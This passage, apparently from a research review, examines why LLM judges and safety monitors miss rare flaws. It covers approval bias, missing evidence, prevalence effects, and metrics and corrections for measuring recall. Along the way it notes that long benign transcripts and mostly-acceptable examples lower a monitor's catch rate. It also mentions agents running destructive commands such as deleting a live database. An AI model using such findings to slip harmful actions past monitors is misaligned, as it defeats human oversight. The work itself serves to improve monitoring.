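Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, call this inclination to approve "agreeableness bias". They had 14 language models write comments explaining the errors in 366 Python programs by high-school students and how to fix them. The same models then judged whether the comments were valid. Experts had checked all the comments from six of the models, and Jain and colleagues used these checks as the basis for comparison.

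Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge with rates of 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that approved every comment.

The most sceptical judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. Its d' is about 1.1, the same as for a judge that rejects 25% of invalid comments and accepts 96% of valid ones. So Gemini found more of the invalid comments because it rejected comments more readily in general.

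All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid comments, which a high criterion alone doesn't explain. If each judge had independently missed 75% of the invalid comments, fewer than 2% would have gotten past all 14. Some comments must have been much harder to fault than others, or the models must share blind spots. Either way, these misses depend more on the particular flaw than on a judge's general readiness to approve.

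This study can't rule out rarity as a cause. Invalid comments were uncommon, and a judge often saw several comments in one prompt, so it could have noticed that most of them were fine. The prompt's worked example also showed a valid comment. The studies by Kamoi, Pandit and their colleagues are better evidence that judges miss flaws for other reasons, because errors were common in both and some models still approved most of the errors.

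Kamoi and colleagues also found that wording affects how readily a judge approves a response. Averaged over the twelve models, judges caught about 17 percentage points more of the errors when asked to detect errors than when asked whether the response was valid, even though the definition of an error was the same. They also caught more when "error" was listed before "no error" among the possible answers. However, these changes made very little difference to the strongest models.

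### Missing information and missing categories

A capable and sceptical judge will still miss a flaw if it can't see the evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that received three passages about building costs and then told a user that the cost of adding a second floor couldn't be determined from them. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range.

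Kumar and colleagues tested this on a larger scale by having three judges look for unsupported claims, with and without the source text. Without the source, the judges' accuracy averaged over good and bad claims was between 56.5% and 58.7%, where guessing would give 50%. With the source, it was between 77.5% and 79.5%. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but the cheapest judge with the source did far better than any judge without it. Most of the numerical predictions they recorded before the experiments turned out to be wrong, but this result doesn't depend on their theory.

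A judge that reviews a coding agent can lack evidence in the same way. A command to delete a database looks the same whether it targets a test copy or the live one, and the judge's input may not show which database the agent is connected to.

#### A judge whose notes had no effect

Sometimes a judge notices the problem but nothing happens. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent adds items to a cart and is supposed to place an order only after the customer confirms it. A language model judged test conversations with the agent, and a separate automatic gate decided whether each conversation passed.

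Human reviewers found nine recurring problems in one batch of conversations, and the system caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the gate caught none. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence interval for the first catch rate runs from 6% to 55%, and the second rate could be as high as 14%. The two batches' conversation numbers overlap, so the smaller batch seems to be part of the larger one.

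In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote down a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or with confirming the order. The judge could score only whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice, and personalised the service. None of these criteria covered such problems, so the judge filed 113 of the 114 notes under "brand voice".

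Even a suitable category wouldn't have helped, because the gate didn't use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent hadn't responded. The zero out of 23 therefore reflects how the developers connected the system rather than how well the judge could recognise defects.

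The notes don't show that either, because Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the 23 confirmed defects had a matching note, and many of the notes may have been false alarms. When two people independently reviewed a sample of 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in nine (11%), while the judge suspected a bug in 57% of its conversations. A gate that failed every conversation with a note might have caught far more defects, but it would probably also have blocked many good conversations.

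The study covers one system, and a single analyst confirmed the 23 defects. The test conversations also included unusually many complicated orders, which the system handled worst. The exact rates probably don't apply elsewhere, but the underlying mistake is easy to make. A developer who asks a judge to score a coding agent's work for correctness, style and efficiency gives it no obvious place to record that the agent deleted something it shouldn't have.

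Simple formatting errors can also cause a verdict to be lost. In the study by Jain and colleagues, about 9.7% of the verdicts were unusable at first because the judge hadn't followed the required format. If a system passed every item whose verdict it couldn't read, some of these errors would lead to missed flaws.

### Judges that resist new definitions

A judge may not apply a rule even when developers write one against a particular flaw. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges on whether requests to an AI system were safe. Removing the safety definition from the prompt barely changed the judges' accuracy, which suggests they relied mostly on what they had learned about safety in training.

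The researchers then changed the definition of unsafe content. One version treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. Another treated even neutral content about a sensitive subject, such as a request for self-harm support services, as unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed only about 5%.

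The judges could follow unusual rules. When a definition said only ball sports were unsafe, most of them applied it correctly. They also changed more than twice as many verdicts when the researchers kept the altered rules but called the two categories "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe". The word "safe" seems to make them apply a standard that the instructions only partly replace.

Adding information about the request had mixed effects. The judges kept more than 70% of their verdicts when the researchers added explanations of local terms and events. Many of those verdicts were already right, and the judges could probably interpret most of the terms without help, so this isn't necessarily a fault. On another set of prompts, with slang and events too recent to be in the models' training data, explanations raised the average F1 score by 0.06. (F1 combines the share of unsafe items found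 with the share of flags that are correct.) Judges were more likely to change a verdict when the words in the request were rare in training text.

A judge that sticks to a fixed standard raises false alarms when it keeps calling self-harm requests unsafe under the first altered definition, and misses violations when it passes neutral information under the second. Misses are likely wherever a developer's rules are stricter than the standard the judge learned. For example, a company might forbid its agent to touch one particular database table, although editing tables is normally harmless. Alloula and colleagues tested requests to AI systems, not the actions of agents, so their study doesn't show how often judges would miss that kind of violation.

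### What this explanation predicts

If difficulty, approval bias and the surrounding system cause the misses, recall should stay low when the same flaws become common. But a judge that starts afresh on every call with the same prompt can't tell how common flaws are, so its recall would stay low regardless. Testing the prediction therefore requires a judge that can learn how common they are, for example by seeing many items in one prompt or by being given the prevalence.

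Approval bias could also be a form of the low-prevalence effect. A model may have learned in training that most of the work it sees is acceptable, and so reject work only when the evidence against it is strong. The tests in which errors were common don't rule this out, because a judge that sees one item at a time can't tell that most of the items are wrong.

Researchers could check by giving a judge the same mix of flawed and harmless items twice, telling it once that one item in 10,000 is flawed and once that half are. If the judge caught many more flaws when told that half the items were flawed, that would mean an expectation of rarity had caused many of its misses. If the other causes are responsible, a judge that passes a destructive command when told that flaws are rare should usually also pass it when told that they are common.

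## Does surrounding benign material change a model's verdict?

There is a simple argument that an AI judge can't show the human low-prevalence effect. Its weights don't change while it works, and if every call starts fresh with the same instructions, it has no information about how common flaws are. It would therefore be just as likely to flag a deleted database in a week with one deletion as in a week with a thousand.

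The argument is sound. If such a judge's recall falls as flaws become rarer, the flaws must have changed, perhaps because only the subtle ones are left. The judge may have learned in training to expect few flaws, but that expectation would make it equally strict no matter how common flaws are in the material it reviews.

Many evaluators don't work under these conditions, though. Rarity can reach a judge, or its cut-off, in at least five ways:

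- Several items share one context, as when a developer submits a whole day's log. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) notes that a judge's earlier scores can also carry over into later calls, for example as a tag on a revised output.
- The prompt states or implies a base rate, such as "genuine problems are very unusual".
- Most of the worked examples in the prompt are harmless.
- Developers raise the cut-off because too many flags turn out to be false alarms.
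- The model keeps learning from a stream in which flaws are rare.

Even a fresh call can include a lot of harmless material, such as the earlier commands that Claude Code's judge sees.

### Harmful sentences in long lists

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) ran the most direct test of how models judge harmful and harmless text in the same context, in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences, mostly from social media, into numbered lists and asked three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) for the numbers of the harmful ones. The tests covered hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments.

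One experiment used lists of 600, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,000 tokens, of which 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% was harmful, with 128 random lists for each setting. Recall rose with the harmful share at every length, for all three models. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, rose too, though the higher base rate alone explains some of that increase. Performance averaged over harmful and harmless sentences was best at a harmful share of about 25%. Beyond that it levelled off or fell, because the models wrongly flagged more harmless sentences. Qwen2.5 and Mistral, which accept longer inputs, showed the same patterns at 15,000 and 30,000 tokens.

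In a second experiment, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200 sentences. Recall fell for all three models as this dilution increased.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser also had the models judge the same sentences one at a time. Recall was generally higher that way, and on the full data sets Llama 3 found 89% to 98% of the harmful sentences. But it also flagged many harmless ones. In one data set, it called 37% of the comments toxic when only 11% were. When the sentences were in lists, the models flagged close to the right number. They suggest that a list helps a model estimate how many sentences are harmful, but not identify which ones.

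#### A good estimate of the total can lower recall

The roughly correct totals may help explain the misses. If a model flags as many sentences as are harmful, it must raise one false alarm for every miss. Suppose half of the list is harmful and the model flags 80% of the harmful sentences and 20% of the harmless ones, which is a d' of about 1.7. If only 5% of the list is harmful and the model flags 5% of it with the same d', it has to raise its criterion so far that it finds only about 42% of the harmful sentences, while its false-alarm rate falls to about 3%.

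Recall would then fall by almost half with no loss of sensitivity, much as it does in people. Precision would fall by the same amount, because precision equals recall whenever the number of flags equals the number of targets. So the drop in precision under dilution isn't separate evidence that the models got worse at telling the sentences apart. Ghorbanpour and Fraser don't report d', so it's unclear how much of the lost recall came from a stricter criterion and how much from poorer discrimination.

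#### Length, number and share change together

The share of harmful sentences is their number divided by the length of the list, so changing one of the three always changes at least one other. Going from 10 harmful sentences in 20 to 10 in 200 lowers the share but also makes the list ten times longer, which mixes the effect of share with that of length. Going from 10 in 200 to 100 in 200 keeps the length fixed, but there are ten times as many harmful sentences and the model has to write out ten times as many numbers, which mixes the effect of share with that of the number of harmful sentences.

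In 1,500-token lists where a quarter of the sentences were harmful, the models usually found harmful sentences most reliably near the beginning and least reliably near the end. They also found open abuse more reliably than implied abuse.

The lists were artificial, made of unrelated sentences, and harmful sentences never made up less than 5% of a list. All three models are old and small by today's standards. The study is good evidence that surrounding harmless text can lower recall, but it doesn't show whether rarity or length causes the drop.

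### Shared contexts in newer models

Martin and Roger found in May 2026 that frontier models missed harmful actions more often in very long, mostly benign transcripts. Other studies of newer models used shorter inputs and looked more closely at the effect of earlier items.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) had twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judge code, forum comments and meals. The models saw each item either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers, 90% of which had the same answer. On average, the history moved verdicts by about five percentage points towards the more common answer. Five earlier items had as much effect as fifty, so a longer run of harmless items did not increase the shift in this range.

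The shift was about twice as large for items that a model judged inconsistently when it saw them alone. Verdicts on clearly bad items, such as code with passwords written into it, hardly changed. That is reassuring about obvious disasters, but there were only seven such items for each kind of judgment. A run of rejections also shifted verdicts about 1.5 times as much as a run of approvals, so a mostly harmless stream has the weaker effect. Temkit couldn't extract a clear yes or no from 7% of the responses, and if all of those had gone against the trend, the effect would nearly disappear.

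These models followed the majority, the opposite of the concept change that people sometimes show. But each harmless item in the histories was followed by the word "yes", so a model might have become more lenient because flaws looked rare, or it might just have repeated its earlier answers.

There is also evidence that putting many items in the same prompt often does little harm. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) gave eight models between 1 and 1,000 tweets per prompt to classify. With up to 100 tweets, six models stayed within two percentage points of their accuracy on one tweet at a time. Adding background text without changing the task didn't reduce accuracy, so length alone was not a problem, at least for prompts with several thousand tokens of instructions and padding.

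However, Pipal and colleagues didn't vary prevalence, and accuracy can hide misses in a rare category. In one of their four tasks, the rarest category made up 4.5% of the tweets. A model that began missing all of them would lose at most 4.5 points of accuracy on that task, and about a quarter of that in the average over all four.

### Stated base rates

A judge can also be told that flaws are rare. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested this with six open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, before and after the training that turns a language model into an assistant. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written each German text, and the prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written.

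Laubrock scored each text by how much more probability the model gave to the answer "AI" than to "human", on a logarithmic scale. These graded scores give an AUC, and from that a sensitivity:

d' = √2 × z(AUC)

The criterion is calculated from the point where the model switches from one answer to the other. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer, so the measured criterion couldn't move. Sensitivity changed by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. A single sentence about prevalence therefore affected these models roughly as low prevalence affects people.

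The size of the shift is also informative. An ideal judge that took the stated share at face value would move its log-odds by

ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(0.2 / 0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

Before assistant training, the models moved only 6% to 51% as far as that. Afterwards, five of the six moved 1.3 to 3.9 times that far. Some of this overreaction reflects a general change in scale, because the trained models also gave more extreme scores to the texts themselves. Wording also mattered, as one model's shift fell by almost half when the sentence named the human share first.

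If a judge overreacted in the same way to "one action in 10,000 is dangerous", it could dismiss very strong evidence. Going from even odds to one in 10,000 calls for a shift of about 9.2 in log-odds, and a judge that shifted twice as far would require evidence 10,000 times stronger than it should. But one in 10,000 is far from the 20% and 80% that Laubrock tested. Many of the models also scored near or below chance on the task, and a judge with clearer evidence might respond differently.

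### Examples that are mostly acceptable

Worked examples in a prompt can suggest a base rate. In 2021, Tony Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured whichever label was most common among the examples in its prompt, a tendency called majority-label bias. *BiasICL* (2025) found the same bias in models that read medical images. The models diagnosed disease more often when more of the examples showed it, and the relationship was mostly nearly linear.

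*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested whether the examples in a judge's prompt bias its verdicts. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared AI-written answers to questions about videos with reference answers, and accepted or rejected each one. It judged the same answers each time, and only the four examples in its prompt changed. The table shows results for 200 answers from one of the paper's two data sets, calculated from the published counts. Two human annotators, with an AI tiebreaker, decided which answers were actually bad.

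| Examples marked acceptable | Bad answers passed | Good answers rejected | Implied d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 38% | 27% | 0.9 |
| 2 of 4 (first set) | 46% | 37% | 0.4 |
| 2 of 4 (second set) | 38% | 32% | 0.8 |
| 3 of 4 | 76% | 6% | 0.8 |

When three of the four examples were acceptable, the judge passed about twice as many bad answers as it did with the other example sets. Its ability to tell good answers from bad (d') stayed within the range of the other sets, so the main change was a stricter criterion for rejecting an answer. The result was similar in the second data set, where the judge passed 71% of bad answers, compared with 42% to 48% with the other example sets.

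Examples that were mostly rejections didn't make the judge stricter. Ahmad and colleagues think this is because the judge already tended to accept answers, but with balanced examples it accepted about as many as the human annotators did, so there is little sign of such a tendency. The study tested only one mostly rejected set and one mostly acceptable set, and the mostly acceptable set also covered a different mix of question types. The result matters in practice because developers may choose good outputs to illustrate what they want.

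### Retuned thresholds and continued learning

Developers can create a low-prevalence effect themselves, even if the evaluator reads each item separately. Suppose an evaluator has a d' of 2.5 and its developers raise the cut-off until at least half of its flags are correct. It would then find about 89% of targets at 10% prevalence, about 46% at 1%, and only about 12% at 0.1%. The evaluator's scores are the same in each case, but the cut-off is higher when targets are rarer. Limiting the share of harmless items it may flag wouldn't have this effect, because that share doesn't depend on how many targets there are.

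Benign traffic can also affect a classifier's verdicts through retraining. When a developer regularly updates a classifier on recent traffic, it also learns that traffic's base rate, with the consequences already described for imbalanced training data.

In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor (2025) changed how common a category was while training a very small LSTM, a neural network that carries some memory from one item in a sequence to the next. The network learned to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into a low and a high category. Both were equally common at first, but later 90% of the numbers came from the low half. People in experiments on concept change widen the rarer category, but the network didn't. On a new sequence in which high numbers were rare, it found only 61% of the items labelled "high", although nearly all of its "high" answers were correct. Albrecht and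 Spektor conclude that it had become biased towards the majority category.

The published results could occur without any such drift, though. The training labels were partly random near the midpoint, so some numbers just below 0.5 were labelled "high". When 90% of numbers come from the low half, these mislabelled numbers would make up about 40% of everything labelled "high". A network whose boundary stayed at 0.5 would miss all of them and find the other 60% or so, almost exactly the reported figure.

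The paper describes the test labels as following the midpoint exactly, which should have given about 100 "high" items, but its results table has 161. Random labelling would give about 155. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that sequential learners drift towards the majority, and we can infer little about language models from a network this small.

### Comparisons of human and model visual search

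The human effect is best established in visual search. Two 2026 studies compared people and models on search tasks, but they can't show whether models share the effect, because both showed a target in half of the displays throughout their detection tasks.

Models can miss many targets even when the targets aren't rare. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, tested three lightweight Google models. With 256 shapes on the screen, the models missed about half of the plain yellow squares hidden among textured ones, but almost never reported a square that wasn't there. In a person, this combination of many misses and few false alarms might look like a low-prevalence effect.

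Newer models do much better on smaller displays. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were 98% accurate at finding a red T among 32 letters, while the older GPT-4o was at chance. GPT-5.5 wrote more reasoning for larger displays, much as people take longer to search them. But its reasoning grew more steeply when the target was present, whereas people's search time grows more steeply when it is absent. Models may therefore have no close equivalent of the human habit of giving up early. Each display was also sent in a separate call, so making targets rarer would not have affected the models' answers unless the prompt revealed the change.

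### An experiment that could decide the question

A better experiment would use the same flawed items throughout and vary prevalence, the stated base rate and length separately. Researchers could start with several hundred flawed outputs from a coding agent, each paired with a harmless version that differs only in the flaw. Every prompt would end with one of these test items, and only the verdict on that item would count. Three things about the rest of the prompt would vary:

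- **Actual prevalence.** The test item follows 99 others, of which none, one, ten or fifty are flawed.
- **Stated base rate.** The prompt gives no figure, or states that half, one in 100 or one in 10,000 of the items are flawed.
- **Length.** The prompt includes more or less background text that contains nothing to judge.

Because the judge gives a verdict on only one item, extra flaws among the earlier items don't lengthen its answer. Padding makes the prompt longer without making flaws rarer. Researchers should run the experiment with and without verdicts on the earlier items. This would separate the effect of seeing harmless work from the effect of repeating "pass". As a control, the judge should see each test item alone with no stated base rate.

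The judge should give graded scores as well as verdicts, so that researchers can calculate sensitivity and the criterion separately. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also draws this distinction for AI overseers. Graded scores can also reveal a shift when the judge passes nearly everything, as in the 24 comparisons where Laubrock's measured criterion couldn't move. Laubrock also found that the order of the answer options moved the criterion considerably, so researchers should use both orders.

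If a model's developer doesn't release answer probabilities, the judge can rate its confidence instead. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains that each confidence level acts as an extra criterion, which gives several points on the curve of hits against false alarms. The slope of that curve, with both rates converted to z values, gives s, the spread of the evidence for harmless items divided by the spread for flawed ones. This allows a measure of sensitivity that doesn't assume equal spreads:

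dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate))

When s is 1, this equals the ordinary d'. The correction could matter here because catastrophic flaws range from blatant to almost invisible, so the evidence for them may vary more.

The three explanations predict different results:

| What changes | If rarity itself causes misses | If training on few examples causes them | If other causes are responsible |
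|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws become rarer among the earlier items | Stricter criterion, similar d' | Little change | Little change |
| The stated base rate falls | Stricter criterion, similar d' | Little change | Little change |
| Padding makes the prompt longer | Little change | Little change | Lower d' if length is the cause |
| The flaw is of a kind that was rare in training, but equally visible | Similar recall | Lower recall at every prevalence | Similar recall |

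A judge might both be poor at recognising an unusual kind of flaw and become stricter when told that flaws are rare. The experiment would show how much each effect contributes.

A stricter criterion isn't always a mistake, so the prompt could also state how much harm each kind of error does. One version could say that half of the items are flawed and that a miss does as much harm as a false alarm. Another could say that one item in 100 is flawed and that a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. The ideal criterion is the same for both. A judge that passed more of the same flaws in the second version would be giving rarity more weight than the stakes justify.

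## How to measure misses when flaws are rare

If one output in 1,000 is flawed, a judge that passes everything is 99.9% accurate, while a judge that finds 60% of the flaws and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless outputs is 99.0% accurate. A developer who compared the two by accuracy would choose the first, even though it misses every flaw.

Developers could identify the useless judge by its recall, but they often don't know a judge's recall because calculating it means finding the flaws the judge passed. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the ordering agent, note that researchers almost always report a judge's agreement with human ratings and not its recall. Agreement has the same weakness as accuracy, since two reviewers who pass nearly everything will nearly always agree.

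### Metrics that change with prevalence

The table shows results for one judge as flaws become rarer. The judge has a recall of 60% and a specificity (the share of harmless outputs it passes) of 99%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity.

| Metric | 50% flawed | 10% flawed | 1% flawed | 0.1% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.5% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Precision | 98.4% | 87.0% | 37.7% | 5.7% |
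| F1 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Recall | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Specificity | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |

Accuracy rises because the judge classifies harmless outputs more accurately than flawed ones, and harmless outputs make up more of the total. Precision falls sharply because there are fewer flaws to find and slightly more harmless outputs to flag by mistake, and this lowers F1 too.

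Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy for choosing between judges. Developers often use a judge to compare how frequently two AI models misbehave. If the true rates differ by some amount, the rates that the judge reports will differ by that amount multiplied by

J = recall + specificity − 1

This quantity is Youden's J. The judge in the table has a J of 0.59, so a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as about 5.9 points in its results. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so ranking judges by either measure gives the same order.

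In 100,000 simulated comparisons of three judges, balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked AI models best 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. Choosing by accuracy did more than twice as much damage to the rankings when violations made up 0.5% to 5% of the labelled examples as when the examples were roughly balanced. (The introduction to the paper also lists recall among the metrics that change with prevalence, but recall is the same thing as sensitivity, which Collot and colleagues later treat as stable.)

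An evaluator's recall is stable only if the mix of flaws stays the same. It will fall if a developer trains a coding agent to stop making its most obvious mistakes, because the remaining flaws are subtler.

Balanced accuracy also doesn't account for how serious each kind of error is. It weights a percentage point of recall the same as a percentage point of specificity. Among 100,000 outputs at 0.1% prevalence, a point of recall is one flaw and a point of specificity is 999 false alarms. A miss therefore counts as much as 999 false alarms at that prevalence, but only as much as one false alarm at 50% prevalence.

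In one of the paper's examples, 83 of 1,000 labelled outputs were violations. Judge A found 63 of them with 133 false alarms, and Judge B found 47 with 69. Balanced accuracy is higher for A, while accuracy and F1 are higher for B. A raised four extra false alarms for each extra violation it found. If both judges kept the same error rates at 0.1% prevalence, that number would rise to about 360. Checking that many false alarms is worthwhile to catch a deleted database, but not a clumsy sentence. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that safety teams may need very high recall, and advise developers to look at the separate error rates too.

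### How many flaws a recall estimate needs

The simplest way to measure a judge's recall is to have people review every output in a random sample, then check how many of the flaws the judge caught. If one output in 1,000 has a flaw, people would have to review about 50,000 outputs in full to find 50 flaws. At a minute per review, that would take one person about five months of full-time work.

Even 50 flaws give only a rough estimate. If the judge catches 40 of them, its estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. Narrowing that to roughly five points either way would take about 250 flaws, which would mean reviewing about 250,000 outputs. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's judge missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions. The 95% confidence interval for that miss rate is about 9% to 30%.

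A judge that catches all 50 flaws in a sample could still plausibly miss up to 6% of flaws in general. If a judge misses a share m of all flaws, its chance of catching n flaws in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when m is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. By the same rule, showing that a judge misses fewer than 1% of flaws would take about 300 flaws without a miss.

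The n in this rule is the number of flaws, not the number of outputs. Suppose people review 10,000 outputs that the judge passed and find no flaws. By the rule of three, fewer than about three in 10,000 passed outputs are flawed. But if only one in 10,000 outputs was flawed before judging, a judge that caught no flaws could easily produce the same result.

#### Errors by the human reviewers

People miss the most flaws when flaws are rare, as when reviewers read 50,000 outputs to find 50. If the reviewers overlook the same subtle flaws as the judge, the judge's measured recall will be too high. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that recall then measures the judge's agreement with the reviewers rather than with the truth.

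Human false alarms distort the estimate in the other direction. Suppose the reviewers find all 50 flaws but also wrongly mark 0.1% of the harmless outputs as flawed, which adds about 50 false alarms. A judge that catches 80% of the real flaws and correctly passes the harmless outputs would appear to have a recall of only about 40%. The paper gives a correction for known human error rates, but the correction assumes that people and the judge make mistakes independently. That is doubtful here, since a well-hidden flaw is hard for both to catch.

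#### Sampling where flaws are likely

Developers can reduce the work of reviewing by sampling suspicious outputs more often. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing company Pinterest does this. An item is more likely to enter the daily sample if many people saw it or a separate model gave it a high risk score. The system then gives less weight to items that were more likely to be chosen, so the estimate still represents everything users saw. For the same number of labels, adding the risk score increased the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

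The method works less well for flaws that the risk model rates as safe, and the flaws that worry developers most may be the ones every model rates that way. Flaws rated as safe rarely enter the sample, and each one that does carries a very large weight, so a few can dominate the estimate. In the company's simulations, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but relying on it too heavily made the interval 2.9 times wider than moderate use did.

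*AMLworld-Compact* (2026) also reduces the cost of running a judge, on a benchmark of money-laundering cases whose correct answers are already known. It keeps every illicit case but only a weighted sample of the harmless ones, so recall is exact and precision is an estimate. This doesn't make it cheaper to find the rare cases in the first place.

### Why reviewing only flagged outputs can't reveal misses

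Many developers have people check only what the judge flags. At 0.1% prevalence, the judge in the table would flag 1,059 of 100,000 outputs, and a careful review would confirm that 60 of them were flawed, a precision of 5.7%. Developers still wouldn't know how many of the 98,941 outputs that the judge passed were flawed, which could be anywhere from none to thousands.

In this example, the passed outputs contain 40 flaws, or about one in every 2,500 outputs. If people also reviewed a random 2,000 of the passed outputs, about 45% of the time they would find no flaws and would estimate the judge's recall at 100%. If they found one flaw, the estimate would drop to about 55%, and if they found two, to 38%.

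Labelling only suspicious items can also mislead comparisons between systems. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), some statistical tests then produced too many false positives, though others remained reliable.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A judge's flagged rate is a poor estimate of how many outputs are flawed, because it leaves out the misses and includes the false alarms. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medical screening. It starts from the two sources of flags, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains:

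flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

If 0.5% of outputs are flawed, the same judge, with 60% recall and 99% specificity, correctly flags 0.3% of all outputs and wrongly flags another 0.995%. The total, 1.295%, is more than twice the true rate, even though the judge misses 40% of the flaws. The correction gives (0.01295 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00295 / 0.59, which is 0.5%. Of 100,000 outputs, then, about 500 are flawed, and the judge passed about 200 of those.

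The correction requires recall as an input, and a developer usually has only a rough estimate of it. Suppose the recall of 60% comes from catching three of five known flaws, and the specificity of 99% from ten false alarms on 1,000 harmless outputs. The table shows the corrected rate at the ends of the 95% confidence intervals for recall and specificity.

| Recall | Specificity | Corrected flaw rate |
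|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 23% | 99% | 1.3% |
| 88% | 99% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 99.5% | 1.3% |
| 60% | 98.2% | −0.9% |

Uncertainty about recall changes the estimated flaw rate by a factor of four, but uncertainty about specificity is worse because it allows the estimate to be negative, which is impossible for a rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval for corrected rates that includes both kinds of uncertainty. If the judge is looking for flaws, the formula multiplies the variance of the recall estimate by the square of the true flaw rate, and the variance of the specificity estimate by the square of one minus that rate. At 0.5% prevalence, those multipliers are 0.000025 and 0.99. So even when recall is estimated from only five known flaws, specificity contributes almost three times as much uncertainty as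 recall.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) based a specificity estimate on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with a specificity of 96.8% to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same criticism. At that specificity, the formula cuts a raw rate of 5% to about 2% but leaves a rate of 20% almost unchanged. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detected violations false. They apply the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches roughly a tenth of the measured rate.

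If the judge flags nothing, the correction's numerator is zero or negative, so it gives an estimate of no flaws however many there are. This happened with the ordering agent's automatic gate. A flagged rate of zero is informative only if the developer has good independent evidence that the judge can catch flaws, because a judge that misses every flaw could produce the same result. If recall were known to be 60%, no flags on 10,000 outputs would imply a flaw rate below about 0.05%.

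#### Reusing error rates

Measuring a judge's recall and specificity once and reusing them for every new AI model can give badly wrong results. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology exam questions, but a judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the same error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

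The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). The correction divides by J, so a low J magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A different method, which starts from human labels and uses the judge to refine them, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

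These were exam answers, and many were wrong, so the exact numbers don't apply to rare flaws. But the same mistake is easy to make with a coding agent. Error rates measured on last year's agent will be wrong for this year's if the new agent's flaws are harder to see. Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

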